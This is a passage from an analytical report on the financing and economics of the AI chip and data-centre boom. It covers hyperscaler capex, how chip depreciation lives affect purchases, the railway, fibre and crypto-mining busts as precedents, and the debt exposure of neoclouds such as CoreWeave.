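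The companies have covered the gap partly by paying less to shareholders. Ehsan reports that the five spent $13.6 billion on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion in the same period a year earlier. That freed about $68 billion, and there is little left to cut. Alphabet also raised about $12.4 billion by selling shares and borrowed $29 billion. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in dollars since 2017.

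The five companies will probably need more outside money. The Next Web (2026), citing figures from Reuters, reports that analysts expected their yearly capex to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their operating cash flow by only about $340 billion. The rating agency S&P, whose forecast also includes SpaceX, expects free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

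When a company borrows to buy chips, its lenders' opinions about chip life matter, even if the company is as rich as Amazon. Amazon is arranging up to $80 billion of finance secured on the hardware it buys, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (冀, 2026), also from Yicai. If Amazon borrowed all of it at 6% and repaid it over six years, it would pay about $16 billion a year. If lenders doubted that the hardware would hold its value and wanted their money back in three years, it would pay about $30 billion a year.

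### Can reported profit affect purchases?

A company's choice of accounting life can greatly change its reported profit. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet telling investors that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. If nearly all of that quarter's $51.4 billion of capex was technical infrastructure, Alphabet bought about $33 billion of such equipment in three months. Depreciating it over six years costs $5.6 billion a year, and over three years $11.1 billion a year. Burry's $176 billion estimate adds up such gaps across five companies and three years. It is harder to tell whether lower reported profit would lead a company to buy fewer chips, but there are three ways it might.

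One way lifetime assumptions could affect chip purchases is through share prices. In October 2026, Meta's shares fell 7% in a day after results that beat forecasts, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*. Alphabet's fell 12.6%, the biggest one-day drop since it listed. Investors were reacting to capex, cash and, in Alphabet's case, earnings well below forecasts after an $8.7 billion loss on investments. Neither company had changed its depreciation. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, argues that investors care "so much more" about earnings per share than about free cash flow. If Schilsky is right, a shorter accounting life would hurt share prices, since it lowers earnings without changing cash flow.

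There is less evidence that lower share prices reduce chip orders. After a 12.6% fall in its share price, a company has to sell about 14% more shares to raise the same amount, but Alphabet's share sales were small compared with its capex. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta announced their spending plans together with the results that made their shares fall, so it is too early to know whether the falls will change those plans. Alphabet and Amazon both said they would spend considerably more in 2027.

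Lifetime assumptions could also affect chip spending through borrowing. There is fairly good evidence that finance can restrain spending, but poor evidence that accounting lives play a part. On 30 October S&P cut its outlook for Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, citing uncertainty about capex and free cash flow. 冀 reports that the extra interest the biggest cloud companies pay over government bonds rose between September 2025 and July 2026 as they borrowed more, although it stayed low for technology companies as a whole. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that credit may set the pace of the AI build-out. Brill runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco and decides whether to buy these bonds.

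Capex and free cash flow don't depend on the accounting life. Many loan limits don't either, because lenders often set them as a multiple of EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), which stays the same if a company halves the accounting life of its servers. Lenders who take chips as security do care how long the chips keep their value, but that depends on economic life and resale prices.

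The remaining way lifetime assumptions could affect chip purchases is through managers, who may protect the profit figure on which their bosses judge them. Jackson, Liu and Cecchini (2009), in *Economic consequences of firms' depreciation method choice*, found that companies using accelerated depreciation, which charges more in the early years, invested significantly more than companies using the straight-line method. Companies that switched to straight-line invested less afterwards. These findings are the opposite of what we would expect if managers simply avoided anything that lowered early profit.

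Book value is a possible explanation. A manager who scraps a three-year-old chip has to report a loss of half its price under a six-year schedule, and no loss under a three-year one. In *The effect of firms' depreciation method choice on managers' capital investment decisions*, Jackson (2008) ran experiments in which managers faced a similar choice between keeping an old asset and replacing it. Replacing it always brought in more cash, so a manager who considered only cash would always replace it.

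Applied to AI, this would mean that long accounting lives make companies slower to replace old chips, and that a company that shortened those lives might buy more chips. I would not rely heavily on this as a prediction, because the 2009 study compares companies that chose different methods and may differ in other ways, and it predates the AI boom by more than a decade.

Managers who change their estimate of chip life cannot quickly change their orders, because they have already committed to future purchases. Fitzgerald's figures for Alphabet include $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four years of capex at the 2026 rate, although the total also covers energy and other supplies.

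### Forecasts that start from money

Many forecasts of computing power start with how much companies will spend and then work out how many chips that buys. These forecasts account for chip lifetime at different steps, and some leave it out.

In the Goldman Sachs Global Institute study *Tracking Trillions*, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) project $7.6 trillion of AI capex from 2026 to 2031, with $5.1 trillion for chips and servers, $2.1 trillion for data centres and about $0.4 trillion for power. They test four supply assumptions (chip life, data centre cost, the mix of chip designs and construction delays) and call chip life the most influential.

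Lee and Greenbaum's table varies chip life from three years to seven and reports total depreciation over the six years, which falls from $4.0 trillion to $2.2 trillion. Spending on chips stays at $5.1 trillion in every column, because they take it from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's sales. The table therefore shows how chip life affects how quickly companies record the cost of chips as an expense, but not how it affects the number of chips they buy.

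Lee and Greenbaum's written argument is about the cost of replacing chips, which can be roughly estimated. With a four-year life, chips bought in 2026 and 2027 for about $1.16 trillion would retire by 2031. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, replacing their computing power would cost about $400 billion. With a three-year life, replacement would cost about $890 billion. With a six-year life, no chip bought since the start of 2026 would need replacing before 2032. Chip life therefore changes the total by hundreds of billions of dollars, as Lee and Greenbaum say, but varying the cost of data centres from $11 million to $19 million per megawatt changes it by $1.1 trillion. Chip life has the larger effect only if owners spend as much on each replacement as they did on the original.

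The calculation also assumes that companies want a fixed amount of computing power and will pay whatever it takes to maintain it. If their budgets are fixed, a shorter chip life leaves spending unchanged but reduces the number of chips running. Lee and Greenbaum price a chip of Nvidia's Rubin generation at $80,500, including its share of the server, so $5.1 trillion would buy about 63 million chips. All of them would still be running at the end of 2031 if chips lasted six years, but only about 39 million would be if they lasted three. The gap in computing power would be smaller, at about 29%, because later chips would do more per dollar.

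Another kind of forecast starts from Nvidia's share price, which reflects the profits that investors expect. Forecasters can estimate the chip sales that would justify the price, and then the revenue that AI companies would need to pay for the chips. In early 2024, Nvidia's market value was consistent with industry-wide sales of about $200 billion of AI chips a year by 2027. Other hardware and electricity add about 80% to that cost, and staff at the companies selling AI software would add at least another 40% to the total. These companies would need about $500 billion a year in revenue to break even, and perhaps $800 billion to make a normal profit.

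In this forecast, the main effect of longer chip life is to give AI companies more time to find customers. If chip sales stayed at $200 billion a year for long enough, the yearly cost of the chips in use would also be $200 billion, however long they lasted. While sales are growing, the yearly cost is lower than sales, because most of the chips in use were bought when sales were smaller. At 35% growth a year, the yearly cost before interest in the year that sales reach $200 billion is about $153 billion if chips last three years and $107 billion if they last six.

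Spending has since exceeded that forecast. In Lee and Greenbaum's baseline, $494 billion is spent on chips and servers in 2026 alone, and they assume Nvidia gets three-quarters of it. Forecasts made much nearer the time have also been too low. According to The Next Web, Wall Street's consensus for AI capex in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. That 50% increase in six months is as large as the difference between assuming a three-year and a six-year chip life, once running costs are included.

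A share price is an even looser guide to the number of chips. If investors expected Nvidia to earn $200 billion a year, that would imply sales of 10 million chips a year at a profit of $20,000 each, but 50 million if competition cut the profit to $4,000. Sales also depend on how long chips last. In a market that has stopped growing, customers who replace their chips every three years buy twice as many each year as they would if they replaced them every six. High expected sales may therefore mean that investors expect a larger stock of chips, or the same stock replaced more often.

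### Replacement purchases in a fixed budget

Buyers have hardly had to think about replacement so far, because the chips now retiring are a small fraction of what they buy each year. When the computing power added each year grows at a constant rate, the share of the chip budget needed for replacement equals the retired share of all computing power ever sold. If additions grow 2.5-fold each year, that share is 6% with a three-year chip life and 0.4% with a six-year life.

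When chip spending stops growing, replacing the computing power of chips that retire each year takes up a larger share of that year's budget. The table shows this share, assuming that spending grew 70% a year up to year 0 and then stays flat, and that computing power per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year.

| Years after spending stops growing | Three-year life | Four-year life | Six-year life |
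|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 16% | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 3 | 46% | 21% | 4% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 7% |
| 5 | 46% | 35% | 12% |
| 6 | 46% | 35% | 21% |

A company with a flat chip budget of $500 billion would spend about $228 billion on replacement in the third year if its chips last three years, and about $21 billion if they last six. The rest can go to growth. With three-year lifetimes, replacement levels off at 46% of the budget only because new chips keep doing the same work for less money. If chips stopped improving, replacement would eventually take up the whole budget.

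The assumed lifetime matters much more when spending falls. If the budget halves in the first year and stays there, replacing old chips takes 91% of it by the third year with a three-year life, leaving almost nothing for growth. With a six-year life, replacement takes 8%. In that case, the companies would still own the large fleet they bought at the peak and could keep adding to it on the smaller budget for several more years.

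## What happened to capacity after earlier infrastructure booms went bust?

If spending on AI hardware follows the pattern of earlier booms, it could fall by much more than half. British railway companies cut their investment by 78% in the five years after 1847, but trains kept running on the lines that were already open, and those lines earned more in almost every later year. Fibre-optic networks and cryptocurrency mining went through similar busts, in which owners lost most of their money but most of the equipment in use kept working. Rails last for decades, so railways could use them in a later recovery, but most of the money in an AI data centre goes on chips that may be obsolete by the time demand returns.

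### British railways in the 1840s

Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) gives figures for the Railway Mania, when private investors rushed to build a national network. The table shows selected years.

| Year | Investment | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £2,129 |
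| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £1,918 |
| 1852 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | 7,336 | £2,045 |
| 1856 | £9.0 million | 1.2% | 8,707 | £2,527 |

Railway shares peaked in July 1845 and had lost 64% of their value by October 1849. Investment kept rising for two years after the peak, and the financial panic of autumn 1847 barely affected it. Companies needed several years to build a line and collected money from shareholders in instalments, so people who had signed up for shares in 1845 still owed payments in 1848. Directors also reasoned that a line would earn nothing until it was finished. AI companies have made comparable commitments, such as Alphabet's $924 billion of future purchases.

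Approvals of new railways fell much faster than construction. Parliament authorised 4,538 miles in 1846 and only eight in 1850. It approved about 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852, so companies had built little more than half of the approved mileage.

The lines carried plenty of traffic but made poor profits. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, running expenses took half of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast. Official plans implied a return of about 7% a year, but these three errors reduced it to about 2.5%, below the roughly 3% that British government bonds paid.

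Established railway companies bought or leased smaller lines, often at high prices, and the sellers almost always did well. The buyers' ordinary shareholders bore the losses. One of them was the novelist Charlotte Brontë, whose shares in one northern railway fell from a peak of £120 to £20.

Railway revenue per mile did not regain its 1845 level until 1856. Investment took longer to recover, and never exceeded £12.7 million a year between 1851 and 1860. The next great wave of railway building came in the 1860s, when real investment was about as large as in the 1840s, according to a separate study by Odlyzko.

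### Fibre-optic networks, 1996 to 2002

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the American telecommunications boom to 1997, after changes in technology and regulation, and the start of the bust to 2000. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost around $100 billion. Executives justified the spending by saying that internet traffic was doubling every 90 days, which would mean growth of about 16-fold a year. Traffic was actually doubling once a year, according to an industry official interviewed by Gerena for *Beyond the Turmoil*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond article.

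Better equipment made the glut far worse. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre in the ground about fivefold, and new electronics let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that 95% of fibre-optic lines were idle. Most of that fibre was "dark", meaning its owner had not installed the electronics needed to send data through it. *Telecom Shakeout, Part II* (Shread, 2001) reported that Qwest, one of the largest builders, objected to the word "glut" because lighting a fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it, and nobody would pay for that without customers. According to the trade publication Light Reading, fibre manufacturers similarly argued that lit capacity was much closer to demand.

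Even so, prices collapsed. The yearly price of a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York fell 89%, from $1.8 million in 2000 to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. Gerena points out that the overbuilding was mostly on routes between cities. Many small towns still had few suppliers and high prices, so customers in one part of the market could face a shortage while another part had far too much capacity.

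Global Crossing, which owned an international fibre network, filed for bankruptcy at the start of 2002 with $22 billion of declared assets. Its network had cost nearly $4 billion to build, according to Light Reading's *Global Crossing Moves Along*. A Singaporean state-owned company paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised business, as CRN's *Global Crossing Emerging From Bankruptcy* reports, and creditors took the rest. That price valued all the company's shares at about $407 million, or ten cents for each dollar spent on the network.

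Global Crossing's network kept running throughout its bankruptcy. A court confirmed the company's rescue plan in December 2002, and it took effect a year later, according to Lightwave's *Global Crossing emerges from Chapter 11* (2003). Cost figures published by Light Reading imply that the company's revenue from telecom services fell by only about 4% between 2002 and 2003, from $2.88 billion to $2.78 billion.

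Other owners sold at similar discounts. Tyco (2004) announced the sale of its undersea network to an Indian company, VSNL, for $130 million. The network covered 60,000 kilometres and had assets of almost $2.5 billion, according to Business Standard, so VSNL paid about 5% of that amount. Network Computing's *India's Tata Group Acquires Tyco Network At Bargain Price* reports an OECD official's estimate that American owners had sold some $30 billion of international telecom infrastructure for about $4 billion.

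These sales moved capacity to owners who could charge less because their costs were much lower. Gerena describes how US LEC, a North Carolina phone company, expanded across 11 states by leasing cheap lines and planned to build its own only where it had enough customers. New construction stayed low for much longer. American broadband providers roughly halved their yearly capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and in 2022 they still spent less than in 2000, even before adjusting for inflation.

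Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, compares the idle fibre to a housing development with streets and sewers but no houses. Buyers eventually put the fibre to use. Purchases of bandwidth to connect data centres rose by nearly 330% between 2020 and 2024, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. The fibre was still useful two decades after the bust because buyers only had to replace the electronics at each end.

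### Cryptocurrency mining in 2018 and 2022

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to guess a number, and the network pays the winners in new coins. The number of new coins is fixed, however many machines take part. About every two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty to match the machines' total computing power, so the public record of difficulty shows roughly how many machines were running.

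Bitcoin's price fell from nearly $20,000 in December 2017 to about $3,200 a year later. Mining difficulty dropped by 31% between October and December 2018 as miners switched off almost a third of the network's computing power. The most common machine at the time, the Antminer S9, earned about $2.20 a day in December and used about $2.60 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 5 cents, it still earned more than its electricity cost. When the price recovered in 2019, miners turned machines back on and bought new ones, and difficulty passed its old peak by the end of June.

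Miners of another cryptocurrency, Ethereum, used ordinary GPUs, including many of Nvidia's gaming chips. When the miners stopped buying, Nvidia's quarterly gaming sales fell from $1.8 billion in mid-2018 to under $1 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2019. Weak demand in China also contributed. Sales did not pass their old peak until the autumn of 2020, more than a year after Bitcoin's computing power had recovered.

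The second bust went differently. Bitcoin's price fell from about $69,000 in November 2021 to about $16,000 a year later, but mining difficulty rose by about 45% during 2022. Miners had ordered machines during the boom, and manufacturers kept delivering them. A typical newer machine earned about $6 a day in late 2022 and used $5.80 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owners with cheaper power kept running their machines and could buy more from those who had to give up.

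The price of the most efficient Bitcoin mining machines fell 87%, from a peak of about $119 per terahash (a trillion guesses a second) in May 2021 to about $16 in December 2022. Nobody records miners' total spending, but enough of these machines to match the Bitcoin network's capacity in late 2022 would have cost roughly $30 billion at the May 2021 price and $4 billion at the December 2022 price.

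The largest failures came in the second half of 2022. Compute North, which ran sites for other miners, filed for bankruptcy in September owing up to $500 million. In November, Iris Energy defaulted on about $104 million of loans secured on machines that were then worth $65–70 million. The machines earned about $2 million a month, while repayments were $7 million a month. Iris had put the loans in separate subsidiaries, so it gave up the machines but kept its data centres. Core Scientific, one of the largest miners, filed for bankruptcy in December. It kept mining under court protection and left bankruptcy in January 2024.

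The mining sites' power supply kept its value. Core Scientific now leases sites to CoreWeave for AI chips. In December 2022 the investment firm Galaxy bought a Texas mining site called Helios for $65 million from Argo Blockchain, a miner that needed cash, and later leased the site's power capacity to CoreWeave. The sites needed extensive rebuilding, but their owners already had large grid connections, which a newcomer could wait years to get. The mining machines were useless for AI because they could do only one kind of calculation.

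### Which parts of an AI data centre would last

An AI data centre combines both kinds of asset. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs about $8.2 billion. The first row of the table is based on the paper's count of about 1,170 GPU racks at $4 million each.

| Part of the campus | Cost | Share | Closest earlier case |
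|---|---|---|---|
| GPU racks | $4.7 billion | 57% | Mining machines |
| Other computing equipment | $0.9 billion | 11% | Electronics that lit the fibre |
| Building | $2.2 billion | 27% | Rails and buried fibre |
| Power supply and grid connection | $0.4 billion | 5% | Miners' power connections |

Computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of the spending, almost the same share as in the Goldman Sachs projection to 2031. A buyer of an empty campus after a bust would have to spend about 2.2 times the campus's original cost to fill it with new equipment. Qwest put the equivalent figure for dark fibre at one to two times, so the long-lived part makes up a slightly smaller share of an AI data centre's cost than it did of a fibre network's.

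Better electronics raised the capacity of old fibre 100-fold, but newer chips can make an old data centre building harder to use. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that racks of ordinary servers often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while current AI racks can draw well over 100, so many existing buildings need an extensive refit. The grid connection is more like railway track, since any generation of chips can use it.

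Kshirsagar, of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that AI may break the pattern of earlier busts, in which investors lost money but society kept the infrastructure. The table shows how much the compute stock depends on chip lifetimes, assuming that purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year up to a peak, then fall as British railway investment did after 1847. It gives the stock as a multiple of purchases in the peak year.

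| Year | Matching railway year | Purchases | Stock: three-year life | Stock: six-year life | Stock: chips never retire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1847 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1848 | 0.75 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1849 | 0.56 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1850 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1851 | 0.23 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1852 | 0.22 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 1855 | 0.26 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

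If chips lasted as long as rails, the stock would keep growing throughout the slump. With a six-year life, it would start to shrink after about six years and fall below its peak-year level by year nine. With a three-year life, it would start to shrink in year four and fall to less than half its peak-year level by year six.

A bust would probably lengthen chips' economic lives, though, because fewer new chips would compete with them for power. That would move the result towards the right-hand columns. Power costs also matter less than they did in mining. In late 2022, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour cost almost as much as a newer mining machine earned, while at late November 2026 prices an H100's electricity costs about 4% of its rent. Rents could therefore fall a long way before owners switched such chips off. A lack of repairs and spare parts might then limit how long the chips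 ran.

### How large the AI boom is

The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, more than in the telecom boom. An earlier draft by Van Nieuwerburgh (March 2026) gives averages for the older American booms. The British figure comes from Odlyzko's data.

| Boom | Period | Average share of GDP |
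|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1845–1850 | 4.6% |
| American railways | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| American telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI, current rate | 2026 | 2.5% |
| AI, projected | 2025–2032 | 3.6% |

The projected figure assumes that developers complete 183 gigawatts of American capacity by 2032, which is far from certain. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate was 2.8% in March and rose by more than a quarter in six months. The averages also cover periods of very different lengths. Spending 2.4% of GDP a year for 25 years, as the American railways did, builds far more than spending 2.5% a year for three.

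AI is an even smaller boom counting only the assets that last. If a third of current spending goes on buildings and power, that part comes to about 0.8% of GDP, the same as the entire telecom boom. Some of the telecom money also went on electronics that soon became obsolete. The remaining 1.7% of GDP spent on AI buys equipment that will need replacing within years.

The historian Liaquat Ahamed (2026), who has written a book about the American railway boom of the 1870s, is "genuinely frightened" by how closely the data-centre boom resembles it in scale. Furman's analysis suggests a milder effect on the wider economy. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one that had no data-centre boom. Because about three-quarters of the extra investment goes on imports, the boom has raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying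 rise in share prices. In the model, losing both would lower growth by about half a percentage point the next year and a quarter of a point the year after.

Furman calls this one model and "not the definitive truth", and it does not forecast chip orders. Still, it distinguishes a bust in which companies stop building data centres, when American customers could go on using AI much as before, from one that begins with AI companies' customers cutting their spending. Demand for existing chips would be at greater risk in the second case.

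### Full use, rich owners and debt

Optimists point out that AI chips are in use, whereas most fibre in 2001 had never carried any data. In early 2026 customers had booked almost every available GPU, and some chips were idle only because their owners had not yet installed them. The unsold servers and falling rents of late November are the first sign that demand could weaken.

Infrastructure owners can lose money even when their equipment is fully used. Almost every mining machine was running when Bitcoin's price began to fall in 2021, and Britain's new railways carried more passengers and goods every year while their shareholders lost money. In both cases, owners had borrowed or invested expecting prices or volumes that they did not get. Chip owners could end up in the same position if a developer serves twice as many users at a third of the price per token. High use today makes it much less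 likely that a bust would leave huge amounts of equipment never switched on, as in telecoms, but a mining-style bust remains possible.

The optimists also argue that AI's largest investors have profitable businesses outside AI. Global Crossing and Compute North had no such income. The hyperscalers could use theirs to finish half-built data centres and wait for demand, as the railway companies did, although their capital spending now exceeds their operating cash flow. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that even these companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in line with their spending.

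Pessimists worry most about companies borrowing to buy assets that lose their value before the loans are repaid. As with Iris Energy's machines, lenders can end up with equipment worth much less than the debt. Railway companies depended more on shareholders, who could not demand their money back, which helps explain why construction continued after share prices fell.

The AI boom only partly fits the pessimists' description. According to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, hyperscalers mostly buy chips with their own money, while outside lenders finance the longer-lived buildings and power supply. Debt often covers 70% to 80% of the cost of those assets. The mismatch between loans and asset lives is worst among the neoclouds, which often borrow against the chips themselves.

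Companies can face large bills even for long-lived buildings. Hyperion, a two-gigawatt data centre for Meta, will cost about $30 billion, close to what Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates imply for the building and power supply without chips. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, an investment firm, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Meta will rent the campus for four years at a time from 2029 and can leave at each renewal. If it leaves, the owners will put the property up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if it sells for less than a guaranteed price.

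The joint venture's bonds run until 2049, so lenders are relying on several future generations of chips to fill the same building. Meta's guarantee protects them if Meta leaves, but it would cost the company most in a bust, when others might also be selling data centres. Such promises are easy to miss in the accounts. The hyperscalers have about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion are not on their balance sheets, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's cited by Van Nieuwerburgh.

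## How exposed are the companies that rent out AI chips?

Neoclouds have no advertising or software business to fall back on, and they have borrowed heavily to buy chips that may lose value faster than the companies can repay the loans. By early December 2026 no default by a sizeable neocloud had made the news, although a small private company's missed payment could go unreported. But lenders had begun to charge neoclouds more and lend to them for shorter periods.

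### How the business works

A neocloud typically leases space and power in a data centre for ten years or more, borrows money to fill it with chips, and rents out the computing power. Large customers sign contracts for several years, often on "take-or-pay" terms, meaning they pay whether or not they use the chips. Smaller ones rent by the hour or for a few months. Because the building lease usually outlasts the customer contracts, the neocloud must keep finding new customers to cover the rent.

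The largest contracts last about six years, the period over which CoreWeave depreciates its servers. CoreWeave's annual filing, reproduced in *Primary documents*, describes a 2025 agreement under which OpenAI will pay up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031, and a 2025 order from Meta worth up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031.

Short contracts pay neoclouds much more per hour than long ones when chips are scarce, but they leave neoclouds exposed if rents fall. CoreWeave's managers said that short-term contracts had helped raise its profit margin in the third quarter of 2026, but they did not say how much revenue came from those contracts.

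Neoclouds also differ in how much they borrow. According to Second Order's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026), Lightning AI says it bought its chips outright, while Runpod rents out machines in its partners' data centres. Google guarantees Fluidstack's building leases, which makes it easier for the landlords to borrow. Nscale has signed $103.4 billion of contracts, but only about $2.6 billion is live. It uses some advance payments from customers to help build its data halls, and receives the rest of its income only after it delivers the chips.

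### CoreWeave's accounts

CoreWeave publishes detailed accounts because it is publicly traded. The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier. The customer shares come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), and the interest and losses come from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
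|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,365 million | $3,661 million |
| Interest | $310 million | $846 million |
| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 67% | 30% |

Interest was about 23% of revenue in both quarters, so rapid growth has not made the debt easier to service. CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million covered only one-fourth of the interest. For the fourth quarter, the company expects interest of $1.05–1.15 billion, and its forecasts imply adjusted operating income, which excludes share-based pay, of $747–847 million.

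CoreWeave's debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $46.9 billion at the end of September. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*, reports that the average interest rate is 7.9% and that $41.6 billion of the debt is "recourse", which means lenders can pursue CoreWeave itself and not just the subsidiary that borrowed the money. CoreWeave could escape only about a tenth of its debt by handing over its chips, the way the miner Iris Energy handed over its machines in 2022.

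CoreWeave's operations brought in $1.98 billion of cash in the quarter, and it spent $9.44 billion on equipment. The $1.98 billion includes $2.13 billion that customers paid in advance for computing power. Without those advances, operations would have used slightly more cash than they brought in. But customers owed CoreWeave $1.74 billion more for completed work than they had three months earlier, so the underlying business was healthier than that shortfall suggests.

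CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue that customers have promised under contract, reached $132.5 billion at the end of September. That is about nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and nearly three times its debt. But CoreWeave must also use this revenue to pay for electricity, buildings, staff and many chips it has not yet bought. It has contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power, but only about 1.7 gigawatts are running, and it can't bill customers for the rest until the sites open.

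Much of that revenue comes from a few customers. One accounted for 30% of third-quarter revenue and another for 24%. If the largest stopped paying, CoreWeave would lose about $1.1 billion of revenue a quarter, more than its interest bill. Revenue was more concentrated in 2024, when two customers provided 77% of it. CoreWeave identifies its large customers only by letters, which it may reassign between periods, so outsiders can't track a customer's share over time. Nebius, another listed neocloud, gets 33% of its revenue from one customer.

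### How a GPU-backed loan works

In a GPU-backed loan, the borrower pledges its chips to the lender, who may seize them if the borrower defaults. Lenders usually want a claim on the customer contracts too. Nebius, for example, borrowed $775 million in July against its GPUs and the payments its customers had contracted to make (Nebius 2026). In a delayed-draw loan, which Lambda uses, the lender pays out in stages as each data hall starts running.

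Suppose a neocloud buys a $100 million cluster with $30 million of its own money and a $70 million loan. It repays $14 million a year for five years. The table, in millions of dollars, compares what the company owes with what the chips would sell for if they lost 30% or 40% of their value every year. It also shows an interest-only loan, in which the borrower repays the whole $70 million at the end.

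| End of year | Owed, even repayments | Owed, interest-only | Chips' value, 30% yearly loss | Chips' value, 40% yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| 2 | 42 | 70 | 49 | 36 |
| 3 | 28 | 70 | 34 | 22 |
| 4 | 14 | 70 | 24 | 13 |
| 5 | 0 | 70 just before repayment | 17 | 8 |

If the loan is repaid evenly and the chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are always worth more than the debt. At 40%, a lender who seized the chips after two years would be $6 million short. The loan stays covered only if the chips lose less than about 34% a year. The interest-only loan is much riskier, because even at 30% the chips cover it for just one year, and by the fifth year the lender would be $53 million short.

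A shortfall in the chips' value does not by itself stop a borrower from paying, because the payments come from rent. At $40,000 per chip, the cluster has 2,500 chips. If the loan costs 8% a year, close to CoreWeave's average, the first year's payment is $19.6 million. With the chips rented 80% of the time and running costs of 61 cents an hour per chip, the neocloud needs a rent of about $1.88 an hour per chip to make that payment.

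At the late November 2026 H100 price of $2.95 an hour, the cluster would earn about $38 million a year after running costs, almost twice the payment. At the October 2025 price of $1.70, it would earn about $16 million, and the neocloud would have to cover the rest of the payment from other sources. A long take-or-pay contract at $2.95 would protect the neocloud from a fall in rents, but the lender would then depend on the customer's ability to pay.

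The investor and writer Feeley (2026) argues in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* that chips lose value faster than neoclouds repay the loans secured on them. His evidence is a 57% fall in short-term H100 rents between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. That is roughly 34% a year, almost exactly the rate at which the loan in the example stops being covered. One-year contract prices fell more slowly, by about 21% a year, and rents have since recovered strongly. CoreWeave's managers said its older Ampere and Hopper chips (the A100 and H100 generations) rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter than in the second.

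However, resale values can fall faster than rents because an older chip also has fewer years of work left. At 10% interest, a chip with six years of steady income left loses about 13% of its value in a year even if rents don't change. Feeley's claim would therefore have been right for many loans at late 2025 prices, but it looks too strong at late 2026 prices.

### The credit squeeze of 2026

The first public warning came in February 2026, when Business Insider reported that the investment firm Blue Owl had failed to raise enough money for a $4 billion data centre for CoreWeave in Pennsylvania. According to *Neocloud Contagion* (Kollmann, 2026), both companies disputed this and said a $500 million short-term loan was in place. CoreWeave's shares fell by up to 12% that day, and other neoclouds' shares also fell.

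Lenders became more cautious from the summer. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* describes the concessions that CleanSpark, a Bitcoin miner, made to finance a data centre for Meta. According to a summary by Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds for 98.5 cents on the dollar, with interest of 7.875% a year. It also had to promise to repay part of the debt in instalments. Investors wanted this protection even though the tenant would be Meta, which has a strong credit rating.

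All four high-yield bonds issued for data centres between July and that article sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. High-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, pay more because the borrower is riskier. Three large banks, Société Générale, Sumitomo Mitsui and MUFG, also became choosier about data-centre loans. Oracle worried lenders further by giving notice that power delays at its New Mexico project might excuse it from some of its obligations. People familiar with the project's $18 billion loan said Oracle would still have to pay rent.

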